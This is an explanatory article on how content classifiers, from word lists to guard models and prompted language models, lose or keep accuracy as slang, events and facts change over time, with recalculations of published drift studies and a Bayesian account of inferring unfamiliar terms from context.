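# How content classifiers cope with new slang, new events and out-of-date facts

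## Content classifiers and the kinds of change they face

A content classifier is an automatic system that labels a piece of text as harmful or harmless. The text may be a post on a social network, a user's prompt to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply. Platforms rely on classifiers because people publish far more than human moderators can read. TikTok, for example, reported removing 150 million videos between July and September 2024, and automated systems had flagged 120 million of them.

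Developers build a classifier from existing text and then run it on text that people write later. In the meantime, words change, events happen, and facts about people and groups go out of date. Researchers call this change in language, topics and norms temporal drift, and it may lower a classifier's accuracy. The practical question is whether a classifier that works out meaning from the surrounding text copes with drift better than one that relies on what it memorised.

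### Four types of classifier

The oldest type is the word list, which checks whether a post contains any of its stored strings of characters. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) merged nine collections of abusive words into a list of 21,263 entries. Most lists attach at most a coarse tag to a word and don't record its different senses, so they give the same verdict to a post about a ratchet in a toolbox and a post that uses "ratchet" as a misogynistic insult.

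A fine-tuned classifier starts as a language model, such as Google's BERT, that has already learned general patterns from a large body of text. Developers then train it further on hand-labelled posts. The associations it learns between wording and labels are spread across its numerical weights rather than stored in a list. It usually reads the whole post and nothing else, then returns a label or a score from a set that its developers fixed in advance. Perspective API, a widely used service that scores comments for toxicity, is a classifier of this kind. Its last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

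Guard models are language models trained to screen the input or output of another AI system. The best-known family is Meta's Llama Guard. Its first version is a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and its third is a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, according to the survey of rival systems in *ExpGuard* (2026). Llama Guard checks the user's prompt for attempts to get round the chatbot's rules and the reply for toxic content, as *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) explains. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compares several guard models, which differ a good deal in what they return. Llama Guard 3 gives a verdict of safe or unsafe and names one of 14 hazard categories. Google's ShieldGemma gives a probability that the text violates a policy written in its prompt. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives yes-or-no answers without naming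 a category.

The remaining type is a general language model, such as GPT-4o, with a written policy in its prompt. It does not need to be trained on labelled posts. Its weights store what it learned in general training, and its prompt contains the policy, the post and anything else the developer includes, such as the rest of the thread or a definition of a slang term.

Guard models and prompted general models overlap. Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, describes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a moderation model that reasons over a policy the developer writes and explains its decision. Sources also disagree about how to classify older guard models. *CoPE* (2025) lists ShieldGemma and WildGuard among systems with fixed harm categories, which need retraining before they can apply a new standard. However, ShieldGemma reads its policy from the prompt, and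 Llama Guard also accepts a custom policy there. The important question is how closely a model follows a policy that differs from the one in its training, and Turk cautions that a prompt alone never fully controls a model's behaviour.

### The training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date of the latest material in its training data. The equivalent for a word list is the date of its last edit. A guard model has two cutoffs, one for the general text used to train its base model and one for the labelled examples used to turn that model into a guard. The labelled examples may be more recent than the general text without adding much information about recent events.

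Users cannot always find out a model's cutoff date. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) lists the cutoffs of the models tested for hate speech detection: September 2021 for GPT-3.5-turbo and October 2023 for GPT-4o. It reports that no cutoff information was available for Perspective API or OpenAI's Moderation API.

The training cutoff doesn't sharply divide the terms a model knows from those it doesn't. Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024), in *NEO-BENCH*, collected 2,505 English terms that emerged around 2020 to 2023 and found that models with later cutoffs handled them better. But the translation systems they tested also did worse on new terms from before 2020 than on ordinary words. A model probably learns little about a term that was still rare at its cutoff. Some researchers therefore sort terms by whether a particular model can explain them correctly without help,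 and call them known or unknown to that model. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, did this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and split 624 Chinese test sentences into 319 with known terms and 305 with unknown ones.

### Four kinds of change

New words are the most visible kind of change. "Maskhole" blends "face mask" and "asshole", and the entry *Maskhole (face mask + asshole)* on Barry Popik's website traces it to a tweet of March 10, 2020, about customers who were rude to pharmacy staff over masks. By late April an Urban Dictionary entry applied it to people who wore no mask in public, and by July *The New Yorker*'s website used it for people who wore their masks below the nose. A moderator who wrote down the definition in March would have missed both later senses, but even a reader who has never seen the word can recognize the hostility from its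 second half.

An old word with a new sense offers no such hint. "Gammon" is cured pork, but since about 2017 it has also been a British insult for red-faced older white men with reactionary views. The Chinese word for Android, the phone software, has also become an insult. Cui and colleagues trace this to social media posts that treated Android as a sign of low status and Apple as a sign of high status, so that "an Android person" now means someone poor or without taste. Both words are still used daily in their old senses. Franzese and colleagues call this polysemy retention, as opposed to the old meaning dying out, and regard it as the typical pattern for hateful vocabulary.

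Old words with new meanings are few, and they are hard to spot because the string is familiar. Only 217 of the 2,505 terms in NEO-BENCH are of this kind, and models tended to translate them literally. McGillivray, Alahapperuma and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging time-dependent lexical features for offensive language detection*, searched for English words whose offensive use grew between 2019 and 2020 and found 21, including "karen" and "simp". The word "beta" appears 49 times in their sample of tweets from 2019, never as an insult, but eight uses in the 2020 sample mocked men as weak. Words can also become more positive, as "sick" did in the 1980s when it came to mean "excellent", and as some slurs do when the people they target use them with pride.

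Sometimes an event creates a new target while the vocabulary barely changes. After the outbreak of COVID-19, people blamed the virus on Chinese people and on Asians generally. A classifier trained on posts from 2018 had no examples of that accusation, so researchers had to collect new ones. *How Much Hate with #china?* (2022) used a BERT classifier that an earlier team had trained on 3,355 hand-labelled tweets about anti-Asian hate in the pandemic. Events can also add vocabulary. Chinese speakers now use "the N-th Room", which comes from a criminal case, to refer to sexual violence.

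Facts about people and groups also change, and the wording of a post may give no sign of it. Suppose that a court convicts a town councillor of fraud in 2023 and an appeal court quashes the conviction in 2025. In 2026 someone posts that she is a convicted fraudster. The post would have been accurate in 2024 but is now a false accusation, even though its words still mean the same thing. A classifier with a 2024 cutoff has memorised the conviction, and nothing in the post indicates that it was quashed. Context can sometimes reveal what a post means, but it seldom reveals whether a fact is still true. Studies of drift in hate speech can easily miss this kind of change. Di Bonaventura and colleagues, for instance, ran one experiment on usage that shifts from year to year and one on new vocabulary, and neither isolates outdated facts.

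A platform can also change its rules while language and the world stay the same. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a test set of 50,000 posts in which a policy change altered the correct label for 10,000. This calls for a different remedy because the standard has changed, rather than what the posts refer to.

### Memorised knowledge and contextual inference

Memorised knowledge is what a model stores in its weights about words, people and events. Contextual inference is working out what a term means, and whether it is harmful, from the local context, which is the rest of the post and the messages just before and after it.

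Two of the tasks in NEO-BENCH show the difference. In one, Zheng and colleagues asked models to define a new term without any context, so that only memory could help. One model defined "angel shot" as a cocktail of whiskey and cream, when it is a code that tells a bartender a customer is not safe. In the other task, models read a passage with the new term blanked out and chose among six candidates, using clues from the passage. This task tests memory as well as inference, since a model must know something about the candidates to pick one.

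A moderation classifier that infers meaning from context should go out of date more slowly than one that relies on recall, because ways of expressing contempt change more slowly than names for despised people. Cui and colleagues give an example sentence in which the speaker refuses to talk to "an Android person like you". Someone who has never met the insult can still recognise it from the refusal and the words "like you", and this surrounding language is old and stable.

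The contrast is one of degree, however, because inference also combines the words at hand with knowledge memorised in training. To recognise "like you" as hostile, a model must have learned how hostile people phrase things. Background knowledge also affects how much it can infer. A reader who doesn't know that phones are status symbols sees that the speaker is being unpleasant but misses that the insult concerns money and class. Noticing only the unpleasantness may not be enough under a policy that treats attacks on groups differently from personal rudeness.

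Those expectations can mislead. Research reviewed by Chance and Chang shows that hate speech classifiers associate the names of minority groups and features of African American English with toxicity, regardless of how a post uses them. Di Bonaventura and colleagues found that models' scores fell on hateful posts from later years, and they suspect a similar cause: models rely on a word's older association, such as "gammon" with ham, because the training data contains more evidence for it. They did not test this explanation separately. A fine-tuned BERT classifier also reads the whole post, so having the context available doesn't prove that a system uses it.

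The context may also offer few clues to a word's meaning. Franzese and colleagues note that people who use covert slurs often choose ambiguous wording deliberately so they can deny the insult later. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026) notes that language models find slang especially hard to detect when it reuses an existing word and the conversation is long. One of its tests largely removes the need to recall what the slang means by giving the model a glossary definition and asking only whether a Reddit comment uses the word in that sense.

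### Counting the two kinds of error

A classifier can miss harmful posts or flag harmless ones. For example, Cui and colleagues report how the comment-moderation service of AliYun, a Chinese cloud provider, performed on 624 sentences that each contain a neologism, which here means a newly coined word or an old word with a new meaning. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
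|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 104 | 386 | 490 |
| Harmless | 8 | 126 | 134 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags (104 of 490, or 21%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags (8 of 134, or 6%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful (104 of 112, or 93%).

F1 for a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower of the two. It is 0.35 for the harmful class and 0.39 for the harmless class. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, here 0.37. It can hide a weaker score on one class. The BERT classifier for anti-Asian hate had a macro F1 of 0.832 over its three classes, but an F1 of only 0.762 on hate speech, the class a moderator cares about most.

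Prevalence, the share of items in a test set that are harmful, is 79% here, so a system that flagged every sentence would get an F1 of 0.88 on the harmful class, well above GPT-4o's 0.72. Real platforms have far less harmful material. If one post in a hundred were harmful, a classifier with AliYun's detection and false-alarm rates would catch about 210 of the 1,000 harmful posts in every 100,000 and flag about 5,900 harmless ones. The true number of false alarms would probably be lower, because the harmless sentences in the test all contain new terms and most everyday posts do not.

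The 386 missed sentences are the kind of error people usually associate with new slang, but the novelty of the words doesn't explain all of them. The same service had an F1 of only 0.47 for the harmful class on ordinary toxic posts.

Classifiers can also wrongly flag harmless posts, for instance when a word is no longer offensive among the people who now use it. Chance and Chang studied 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. The annotators, who belonged to those groups, had to assume that the author did too before judging whether the use was friendly. A classifier that sees only the text often can't tell whether the author belongs to the group, and if it treats the word as an attack, it silences the people the rule was meant to protect.

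McGillivray and colleagues examined both kinds of error in one system, which they trained on tweets from 2019 and tested on tweets from 2020. The system relied heavily on a list of offensive words. Two annotators sorted its 297 errors and agreed on the cause of 178. The system had flagged a harmless use of a potentially offensive word in 96 of these, and had missed an offensive word that was absent from the list in only 20. The team concluded that better use of context would probably help more than better detection of changed words. This favours contextual inference, but the test covered a single year of English tweets, and a system built around a word list is bound to flag harmless uses more often than a language model would.

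## How classifiers that depend on learned words lose accuracy

The associations that a classifier learns between words and verdicts stay fixed once its training ends.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest text classifiers, makes this easy to see. It gives each word in its vocabulary a weight and scores a post by adding up the weights:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A linear classifier gives a post the score Σwᵢxᵢ + b, where xᵢ is how often word i occurs in the post, wᵢ is its weight, and b is a constant. Training raises the weights of words that are more common in harmful posts than in harmless ones, and lowers the rest. If the score passes a threshold, the classifier labels the post harmful. A word coined after training has no weight, so it adds nothing to the score, however vicious it is. A word whose meaning changes after training keeps its old weight. "Gammon", now also a British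 insult, keeps the weight it had when people only used it for meat, and a slur that its targets have since reclaimed keeps the weight of an insult.

A fine-tuned BERT classifier splits an unfamiliar word into fragments from its vocabulary and uses the surrounding text to interpret them, so the same word can affect the classification differently in two posts. But fine-tuning only trains the model to match the training labels. If a handful of words can separate the harmful training posts from the harmless ones, fine-tuning does little to make the model learn anything subtler.

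General language models may also carry fixed associations with words. When Franzese and colleagues used one to sort candidate words for their lexicon, they gave it only each word's dictionary definitions, not the word itself. They expected that a model given the word would treat currently offensive words as if they had always been offensive.

### Training on one period and testing on later ones

Researchers usually test a classifier by shuffling the labelled posts and setting some aside, which is called a random split. The test posts then come from the same weeks as the training posts and mention the same people. A chronological split, which trains on older posts and tests on newer ones, is closer to what happens on a platform.

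In *Time of Your Hate* (2020), Florio, Basile and colleagues made an early measurement of this kind for hate speech, working on an Italian service that monitors tweets about migrants, Muslims and Roma. They trained two classifiers on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017: AlBERTo, an Italian version of BERT, and a linear support vector machine (SVM), an older method that also computes a weighted sum. They tested both on monthly samples of about 2,000 tweets from September 2018 to February 2019. Over those six months, F1 on hateful tweets fell from 0.557 to 0.330 for AlBERTo and from 0.540 to 0.256 for the SVM.

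Those are large losses, but the share of hateful tweets in the samples also fell, from 32.5% to 8.6%, and a lower prevalence reduces precision even if the error rates stay the same. If both classifiers had kept their September error rates, AlBERTo's F1 with February's share of hateful tweets would have been about 0.32 and the SVM's about 0.25, very close to the real scores. Florio and colleagues mention the lower share as a likely factor but did not make this calculation. AlBERTo's detection rate rose from 54% to 71%, as it flagged a larger share of both hateful and non-hateful tweets.

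The same paper has better evidence of drift. On the February tweets, a version of AlBERTo trained on tweets from the five preceding months had a macro F1 of 0.679, compared with 0.587 for the version trained on tweets from 2015 to 2017. Both versions were tested on the same tweets, so a change in prevalence can't explain the gap. Some of the gap may still come from how the team collected the data, because Twitter's software had cut off the older training tweets at 140 characters.

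In the main experiment of *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) compared two classifiers trained on equal amounts of data from different periods. A large German newspaper gave them 256,173 reader comments from November 2018 to June 2020, of which its moderators had rejected 16,850. One training set stopped at November 2019, and the other sampled the whole period. They tested both classifiers on the same comments from the last eight months. The classifier trained on the older data had an F1 of 0.590, and the other scored 0.632.

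The monthly gap rose from 0.04 in November 2019 to 0.12 in March 2020, when the pandemic dominated the news. These classifiers used only the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs, and the older training set contained no pandemic vocabulary. "Corona" occurred 123 times in the test comments from January and February and 3,019 times in those from March and April. "Lockdown" and "Maskenpflicht" (the duty to wear a mask) were also new.

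However, the classifier that had trained on some pandemic comments also declined, from 0.693 in November to 0.572 in June. This may be partly because only a third of its training comments came from the test period. The newspaper's moderators may also have changed what they rejected, or the share of rejected comments may have shifted from month to month. The gap between the two classifiers is therefore a fairer estimate of how much old training data hurts performance than either decline alone.

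In a further test, Justen and colleagues divided the comments into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each and ran it on all the others. F1 dropped by as much as 0.31 on later blocks but hardly at all on earlier ones. They attribute this to news accumulating, since readers in 2020 still mentioned stories from 2019 but readers in 2019 could not have mentioned a lockdown.

### When new vocabulary matters and when it doesn't

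A change in vocabulary does not always reduce accuracy. Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, collected Reddit comments from 36 consecutive months, starting in March 2017. For each month, they further trained a fresh copy of BERT on a million unlabelled news comments from that month. They then tested how well every copy predicted hidden words in political comments. For each test month, the copy adapted to that month did best. The copy adapted to April 2017 did 5.7% worse on comments from December 2019 than a control model trained on comments from the whole period.

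Proper nouns made up under 5% of the hidden word fragments but accounted for 37% of the improvement that came from matching the month. The last fragment of "Kavanaugh", for example, did not appear in any name in the 2017 test comments. It appeared in 107 of 5,000 comments in September 2018, around Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, and in no more than nine a month after December 2018.

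Röttger and Pierrehumbert then had models classify comments by which of five political forums they came from. The task does not involve detecting harm, but each forum supplied the same number of comments every month, so changes in prevalence could not affect the results. Training on labelled comments from the same month as the test comments helped, and classifiers generally did better on past months than on future ones. Further training on that month's news brought no clear benefit. New words reduce a classifier's accuracy when the right label depends on them, and the new names the models learned from the news did little to distinguish the forums, presumably because all five were discussing Kavanaugh.

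In one set of English tweets, the label did depend on new names. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) compared random and chronological splits on five data sets in four languages in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*. They sorted the abusive and harmless posts by date separately, so every training and test set had the same share of abuse. The table gives macro F1 for RoBERTa (a BERT variant trained on more text) on the English sets and for BERT models in the relevant language on the others.

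| Data set | Time span | Random split | Chronological split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, sexism and racism | 33 months | 0.833 | 0.663 | 0.169 |
| Italian tweets, immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 26 months | 0.748 | 0.651 | 0.097 |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 0.734 | 0.727 | 0.008 |
| Chinese Weibo comments, sexism | 8 years | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.007 |
| English tweets, general abuse | 10 days | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.005 |

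Classifiers mostly lose more accuracy over longer periods, but the Chinese comments cover eight years and the score barely changed. Jin and colleagues attribute this partly to how each team searched for posts. The Chinese team used general terms such as "feminism". The search terms for the first English set included the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show that people tweeted about mostly near the end of the period. In the older tweets, the words most strongly associated with abuse were "sexist", "women" and "islam". In the newer ones, they were "kat", "#mkr" and "andre", two of which are names from the show.

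The classifiers tended to miss tweets that attacked Kat by name unless they also contained a word such as "girls" or "her". The best model on this set, a RoBERTa previously trained on 11 hate speech data sets, caught 84% of abusive tweets under the random split and 40% under the chronological one. Its precision on abusive tweets rose from 83% to 88%. It still recognised abuse in familiar words and missed the rest, as a model with fixed word associations should. The loss may be smaller on most platforms, where abuse is more varied, because a single television show supplied much of the later abuse here.

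In the same experiment, reading the context did not slow the decline. RoBERTa, which reads the whole tweet, lost 0.169 on these tweets, while logistic regression, which ignores word order, lost 0.160. RoBERTa was still the better classifier on both splits. Its fine-tuning tweets had hardly mentioned the show, and it had apparently not learned to recognise contempt for someone whose name was unfamiliar.

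OpenAssistant, a general language model with 30 billion parameters, was given a one-line instruction and no training on the labelled tweets. Its score rose from 0.643 on the random split to 0.715 on the chronological one, so it was well behind RoBERTa on the random split but ahead of it on the later tweets. Jin and colleagues suspect that the later tweets were easier because more of them contained swear words (8.4% against 5.6%). OpenAssistant also dates from years after the show aired and may have learned about it in training. The result therefore favours general models over narrowly trained ones but doesn't establish whether inference or memory was responsible.

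The team also tried deleting words tied to particular topics. The most thorough version narrowed the gap between the best model's scores on a random split and on later tweets from 0.129 to 0.097. But both scores fell, and the gap narrowed only because the random-split score fell further. The score on later tweets dropped from 0.747 to 0.721.

Published figures for drift often lack the controls that Jin and colleagues used. For example, *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) reports that models from an earlier study dropped from 90% to 76% accuracy on newer posts. But the newer posts also came from a different data set, and accuracy depends on the mix of harmful and harmless posts.

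### Twenty language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022

Most of the studies so far concern classifiers trained on labelled posts from one period. In June 2025, Di Bonaventura and colleagues asked whether language models that need no such training stay accurate for longer. Their first experiment used 3,000 English Reddit posts, written between 2017 and 2022, from the data set in *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data* (Haber, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023). The 20 models had to label each post "respectful" or "toxic". They ranged from small open models such as Google's FLAN-T5 to GPT-4o, and included Perspective API and OpenAI's Moderation API. All of them are old by now, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models do.

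For each year t the team computed the macro F1, and then averaged over the T years:

time-sensitive macro F1 = (1/T) × (F1₁ + F1₂ + … + F1_T)

GPT-4o did best, with 0.708. However, its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.762 in 2017 to 0.603 in 2022, while its F1 on harmless posts hardly changed (0.737 and 0.742). Most models got worse on hateful posts and better on harmless ones. For mT0-large, an open multilingual model, F1 fell from 0.505 to 0.381 on hateful posts and rose from 0.546 to 0.629 on harmless ones.

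Training on deliberately difficult examples did not help. The experiment included four RoBERTa classifiers from successive rounds of a project in which people wrote posts to fool the current model. The first-round classifier averaged 0.598, and the three later ones averaged between 0.553 and 0.592.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues attribute the falling scores on hateful posts to older word associations. Missing information can't explain the fall for GPT-4o, because its training cutoff is later than every post in the test. There is also a simpler explanation, which accounted for most of the fall in the Italian study.

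### How much of the decline is prevalence

The following calculation is not in the paper. It uses only the scores that Di Bonaventura and colleagues published.

The share of posts that were hateful fell from about 50% in 2017 to about 29% in 2022, judging by FLAN-T5-small's scores. The model had an F1 of exactly 0 on hateful posts in every year, so it apparently labelled everything harmless. Its recall on harmless posts would then be 1 and its precision would be p, the share of posts that are harmless. This gives F = 2p/(1 + p), or p = F/(2 − F). Its F1 on harmless posts was 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022, so p was 0.505 and then 0.706. The Moderation API flagged very little, and its scores give nearly the same hateful shares, 50% and 30%, assuming it raised no false alarms.

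GPT-4o's error rates can be calculated from its 2017 F1 scores. In a sample of 1,000 posts, let C be the number of hateful posts it caught, P the number of harmless posts it passed and E its total number of errors, so that C + P + E = 1,000. Its F1 is 2C/(2C + E) on hateful posts and 2P/(2P + E) on harmless ones. The 2017 scores give C = 400, P = 350 and E = 250. If 495 of the posts are hateful and 505 harmless, GPT-4o missed 95 hateful posts and wrongly flagged 155 harmless ones, which gives a detection rate of about 81% and a false-positive rate of about 31%.

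The middle column below keeps those two rates and changes only the share of hateful posts. The last column repeats the calculation with GPT-4o's real scores for 2022.

| Per 1,000 posts | 2017 | 2022, if error rates had not changed | 2022, from the published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 495 | 294 | 294 |
| Caught | 400 | 237 | 238 |
| Missed | 95 | 57 | 56 |
| Harmless posts | 505 | 706 | 706 |
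| Wrongly flagged | 155 | 216 | 257 |
| F1 on hateful posts | 0.762 | 0.635 | 0.603 |

The change in prevalence alone lowers the F1 from 0.762 to about 0.63, four-fifths of the reported fall. The rest comes from a rise in the false-positive rate from 31% to 36%. The detection rate stayed at 81%, but it should have fallen if GPT-4o had been failing to recognise newer insults.

The same calculation shows no decline for mT0-large, which the paper singles out as an example of long-term decline. Its implied detection rate is 49% and its implied false-positive rate is 44% in both years. Perspective API's rates barely change either.

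Even GPT-4o's extra false alarms may be due to chance. Its two scores for 2017 exactly match a sample of 120 posts with 48 correctly flagged, 42 correctly passed and 30 errors. The 2017 scores of Perspective API and several other models also fit a sample of 120. If the sample was that small, about 60 of the posts were harmless, and a false-positive rate of 31% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

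All this is inferred from rounded scores. The shares are also approximate because the team left posts out of FLAN-T5-small's score when the model gave no usable answer. Counting the hateful posts in the data set by year would settle the question, and this may be easy because Haber and colleagues published their corpus with detailed metadata. Until someone does it, the experiment is weak evidence that language models get worse at recognising hate as usage changes. Annual detection and false-positive rates would be a better measure than F1 because neither depends on how common hateful posts are.

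### Replacing a familiar word with a new one

The second experiment by Di Bonaventura and colleagues avoids much of this difficulty, because it compares each sentence with its own twin. NEO-BENCH contains pairs of sentences that differ in one place, where a neologism replaces a familiar word of the same meaning and part of speech. The team took 341 pairs from Reddit, and three of its members labelled them as hateful or not. The two sentences in a pair should get the same verdict. The label flip rate measures how often they don't:

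label flip rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[ŷ(s₁) ≠ ŷ(s₂)]

Here N is the number of pairs, s₁ is the sentence with the familiar word, s₂ is the one with the neologism, and ŷ is the model's prediction. The bracket equals 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree.

| Model | Label flip rate | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-large | 16.0% | 0.474 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 14.9% | 0.489 |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 0.664 |
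| Perspective API | 2.9% | 0.707 |
| Moderation API | 0% | 0.484 |
| FLAN-T5-small | 0% | 0.485 |

Six of the 20 models changed their verdict on more than a tenth of the pairs. GPT-4o changed its verdict on about 32 pairs and Perspective API on about 10.

A model that calls every sentence harmless has a flip rate of 0 whatever word the researchers put in, so the zeros at the bottom are not a sign of robustness. Such a model can be identified by its macro F1, which is just under 0.5 because it scores nearly 1 on the harmless class and 0 on the hateful class. DeepSeek LLM-7b also had a flip rate of 0, but it failed to answer as instructed on 98% of the new sentences, so its rate is based on only a handful of pairs.

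Only about 6% of these sentences, or roughly 20 of the 341, were hateful, according to the same formula as before, p = F/(2 − F). NEO-BENCH's terms are mostly words like "doomscrolling" and "long covid". The experiment therefore mainly measures whether an unfamiliar word changes the verdict on a harmless sentence, and provides little evidence about missed insults. A classifier that seldom flags anything has an advantage in such a test, which may be part of why Perspective API did well. The rate also counts every changed verdict equally, whether the change corrected an error or introduced one.

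It isn't clear that novelty caused the flips. The experiment had no control in which one familiar word replaced another, and some models may be sensitive to any change of wording. If the flips occurred because a term was missing from the training data, they should be more common for terms that appeared after a model's cutoff. But GPT-3.5-turbo, with a cutoff of September 2021, flipped on 12.4% of pairs with terms from 2020, 21.8% for 2021 and 12.4% for 2022. The type of neologism made little difference. Averaged over all the models, the flip rate was 6.5% for blends and other words built from existing ones, 6.4% for wholly new terms and 5.3% for old words with new meanings.

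Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have flipped more often than some smaller and older classifiers because larger models memorise more of their training text, but they didn't test this. The explanation would fit the idea that recall makes a classifier brittle. However, GPT-4o also had the second-best macro F1 on these sentences, so any memorisation didn't make it a poor classifier overall.

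### Whether scores on fixed benchmarks predict any of this

Developers usually choose a classifier by its score on a fixed benchmark, a test set that stays the same from year to year. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked the 20 models on four such benchmarks and compared these rankings with those from their own two experiments. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when they are unrelated. Brackets show 90% confidence intervals.

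| Fixed benchmark | Reddit posts, 2017–2022 | Sentence pairs with neologisms |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.13) | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.32) |
| Dynabench | −0.15 (−0.50 to 0.24) | −0.31 (−0.61 to 0.08) |
| HateXplain | −0.25 (−0.58 to 0.14) | −0.19 (−0.53 to 0.21) |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 (−0.60 to 0.11) | 0.19 (−0.20 to 0.53) |

They conclude that fixed benchmarks are an unreliable guide to performance on changing language. All eight intervals include zero, but with only 20 models, the data can't rule out a modest positive relation in any of the eight cases. They add that the fixed benchmarks agree better with one another, with an average correlation of 0.36. But one pair, Dynabench and HateXplain, raises that average with a correlation of 0.86, and the other five pairs average 0.26.

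The choice of models may also have lowered some of the correlations. The four RoBERTa classifiers were trained on successive rounds of Dynabench. Those from rounds two to four take the top three places on both Dynabench and HateCheck, but rank ninth to eleventh on the Reddit posts. They would probably have done worse on any data unlike their training examples, including posts from the same year.

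## How a model infers the meaning of an unknown term

A classifier may be able to infer what an unfamiliar word means, or at least whether it is harmful, from the word itself and the text around it.

### Clues in the word and around it

The parts of a word can reveal its meaning. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) collected 4,271 Korean neologisms and asked 21 language models to define 2,504 of them without any context. Among words that appeared after a model's cutoff, commercial models correctly defined 19.5% of those whose parts make the meaning clear, but only 1.9% of those whose parts reveal little about it. Abbreviations are especially hard because most of the original phrase is missing. For example, one Korean word for a sudden awkward silence keeps only one syllable from each of three words.

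Familiar parts of a new term can also mislead a model. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, one model translated "doomscrolling" into Chinese as doom rolling in the decline of civilization. One of the Korean abbreviations can be split into two existing words, and models defined it from those words instead of the phrase it stands for.

In Chinese, the clue may be how a term sounds or looks. *CNEO-BENCH* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "886", which sounds like "bye-bye" when read aloud in Mandarin. Some writers split a character into its visual components and write them separately. The test included only 23 of these split characters, of which GPT-5.1 correctly defined 22% and Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese model, defined 83%.

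Grammar narrows the possibilities further. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (Okatsu, Takada and colleagues, 2026) discusses the chat message "How much djs left?" A reader who has never seen "djs" can tell that it is a noun for something that can run out. *KoNeoBench* (2026) points out that in Korean, a model must first work out where the new word stops, because particles and endings attach directly to it.

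If a sentence applies the term to a person, the term may be an insult. For example, the Chinese insult "an Android person like you" uses a word for phones to describe the person being addressed.

The phrasing can then show what the speaker is doing. Refusing someone's company or wishing them gone suggests contempt, while words about price, stock and delivery suggest a sale. "Left" in the "djs" message hints that something is for sale but doesn't show what it is or whether selling it is legal.

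Neighbouring messages can mention the topic, use the unknown term in a clearer sentence or show how other people react to it. But several conversations often run through a group chat at once, so the message just above may belong to a different one. The model has to work out which messages are relevant, and giving it more of the chat can add irrelevant messages as well as useful ones.

### Combining context with prior knowledge

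Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much these clues should count. For a term with one harmful and one harmless sense:

odds(harmful sense given term and context) = odds(harmful sense given term) × P(context given harmful sense) / P(context given harmless sense)

The odds are the probability of the harmful sense divided by the probability of the harmless one. The prior odds, which are the odds before the model considers the context, come from memory. They are multiplied by a ratio that measures how much likelier the wording is if the term has its harmful sense than if it has its harmless one. Estimating that ratio takes both the context and general knowledge of how people talk. Language models don't explicitly calculate any of this, but the formula shows what a good reader would conclude from the same information.

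In an invented example, some people start calling refugees "kettles". A model that has only seen the word used for the kitchen appliance might give the insult prior odds of 1 to 99. If "I'm so sick of these kettles" is 50 times likelier when the word means refugees, reading that sentence raises the odds to 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%. "There were two kettles in the shop" is equally likely under both senses, so reading it would instead leave the probability at 1%.

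If the developer puts a definition of the insult in the prompt, the prior odds might rise to 1 to 1. The same two sentences then give very different results:

| Wording | Prior odds of 1 to 99 | Prior odds of 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile, 50 times likelier under the harmful sense | 34% | 98% |
| Neutral, equally likely under both senses | 1% | 50% |

The definition is enough to classify the hostile case but not the neutral one. A classifier that flagged every post it scored at 50% would flag many posts about appliances.

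Strong context can also overcome a low prior. In "I don't want kettles living on my street", the appliance reading makes almost no sense. If that wording is 10,000 times more likely under the harmful sense, the probability of the harmful sense rises from 1% to 99% without any definition.

Several weaker clues can have the same effect. Suppose the person who wrote "I'm so sick of these kettles" uses the word in another sentence that is also 50 times more likely under the harmful sense. Multiplying the odds by 50 again raises the probability from 34% to 96%. This assumes the two clues are independent given the sense of the word. But someone annoyed with a broken appliance may well complain about it twice, so the second complaint should usually count for less than the first.

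Context can't help with a sense that the model never considers, because prior odds of zero stay at zero. Very low prior odds cause nearly the same problem. At 1 to 9,999, the complaint about kettles raises the probability of the insult to just 0.5%. The model may also be choosing between two wrong senses. In the "djs" message, the term meant David Jones, an Australian department store, but a model took it for a misspelling or abbreviation related to discounts.

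A literal reading may also fit the sentence just as well as the harmful one does. "Send the kettles back" is hostile if it refers to refugees, but a shop manager could say it about a faulty delivery. The ratio is then close to 1, and the verdict depends almost entirely on memory. This makes deliberately ambiguous coded terms especially hard to catch.

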